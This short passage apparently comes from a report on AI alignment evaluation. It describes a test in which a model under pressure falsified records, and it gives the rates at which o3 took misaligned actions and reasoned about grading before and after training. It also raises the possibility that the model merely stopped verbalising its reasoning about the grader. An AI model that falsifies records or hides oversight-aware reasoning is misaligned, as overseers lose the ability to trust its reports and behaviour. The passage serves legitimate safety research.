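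Good behaviour after further training is equally hard to interpret. In a test where the model was under pressure to falsify records, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% at the late capabilities checkpoint to 0.7% in the released o3, and reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model now behaved well for the intended reasons or had stopped verbalising its reasoning about the grader.
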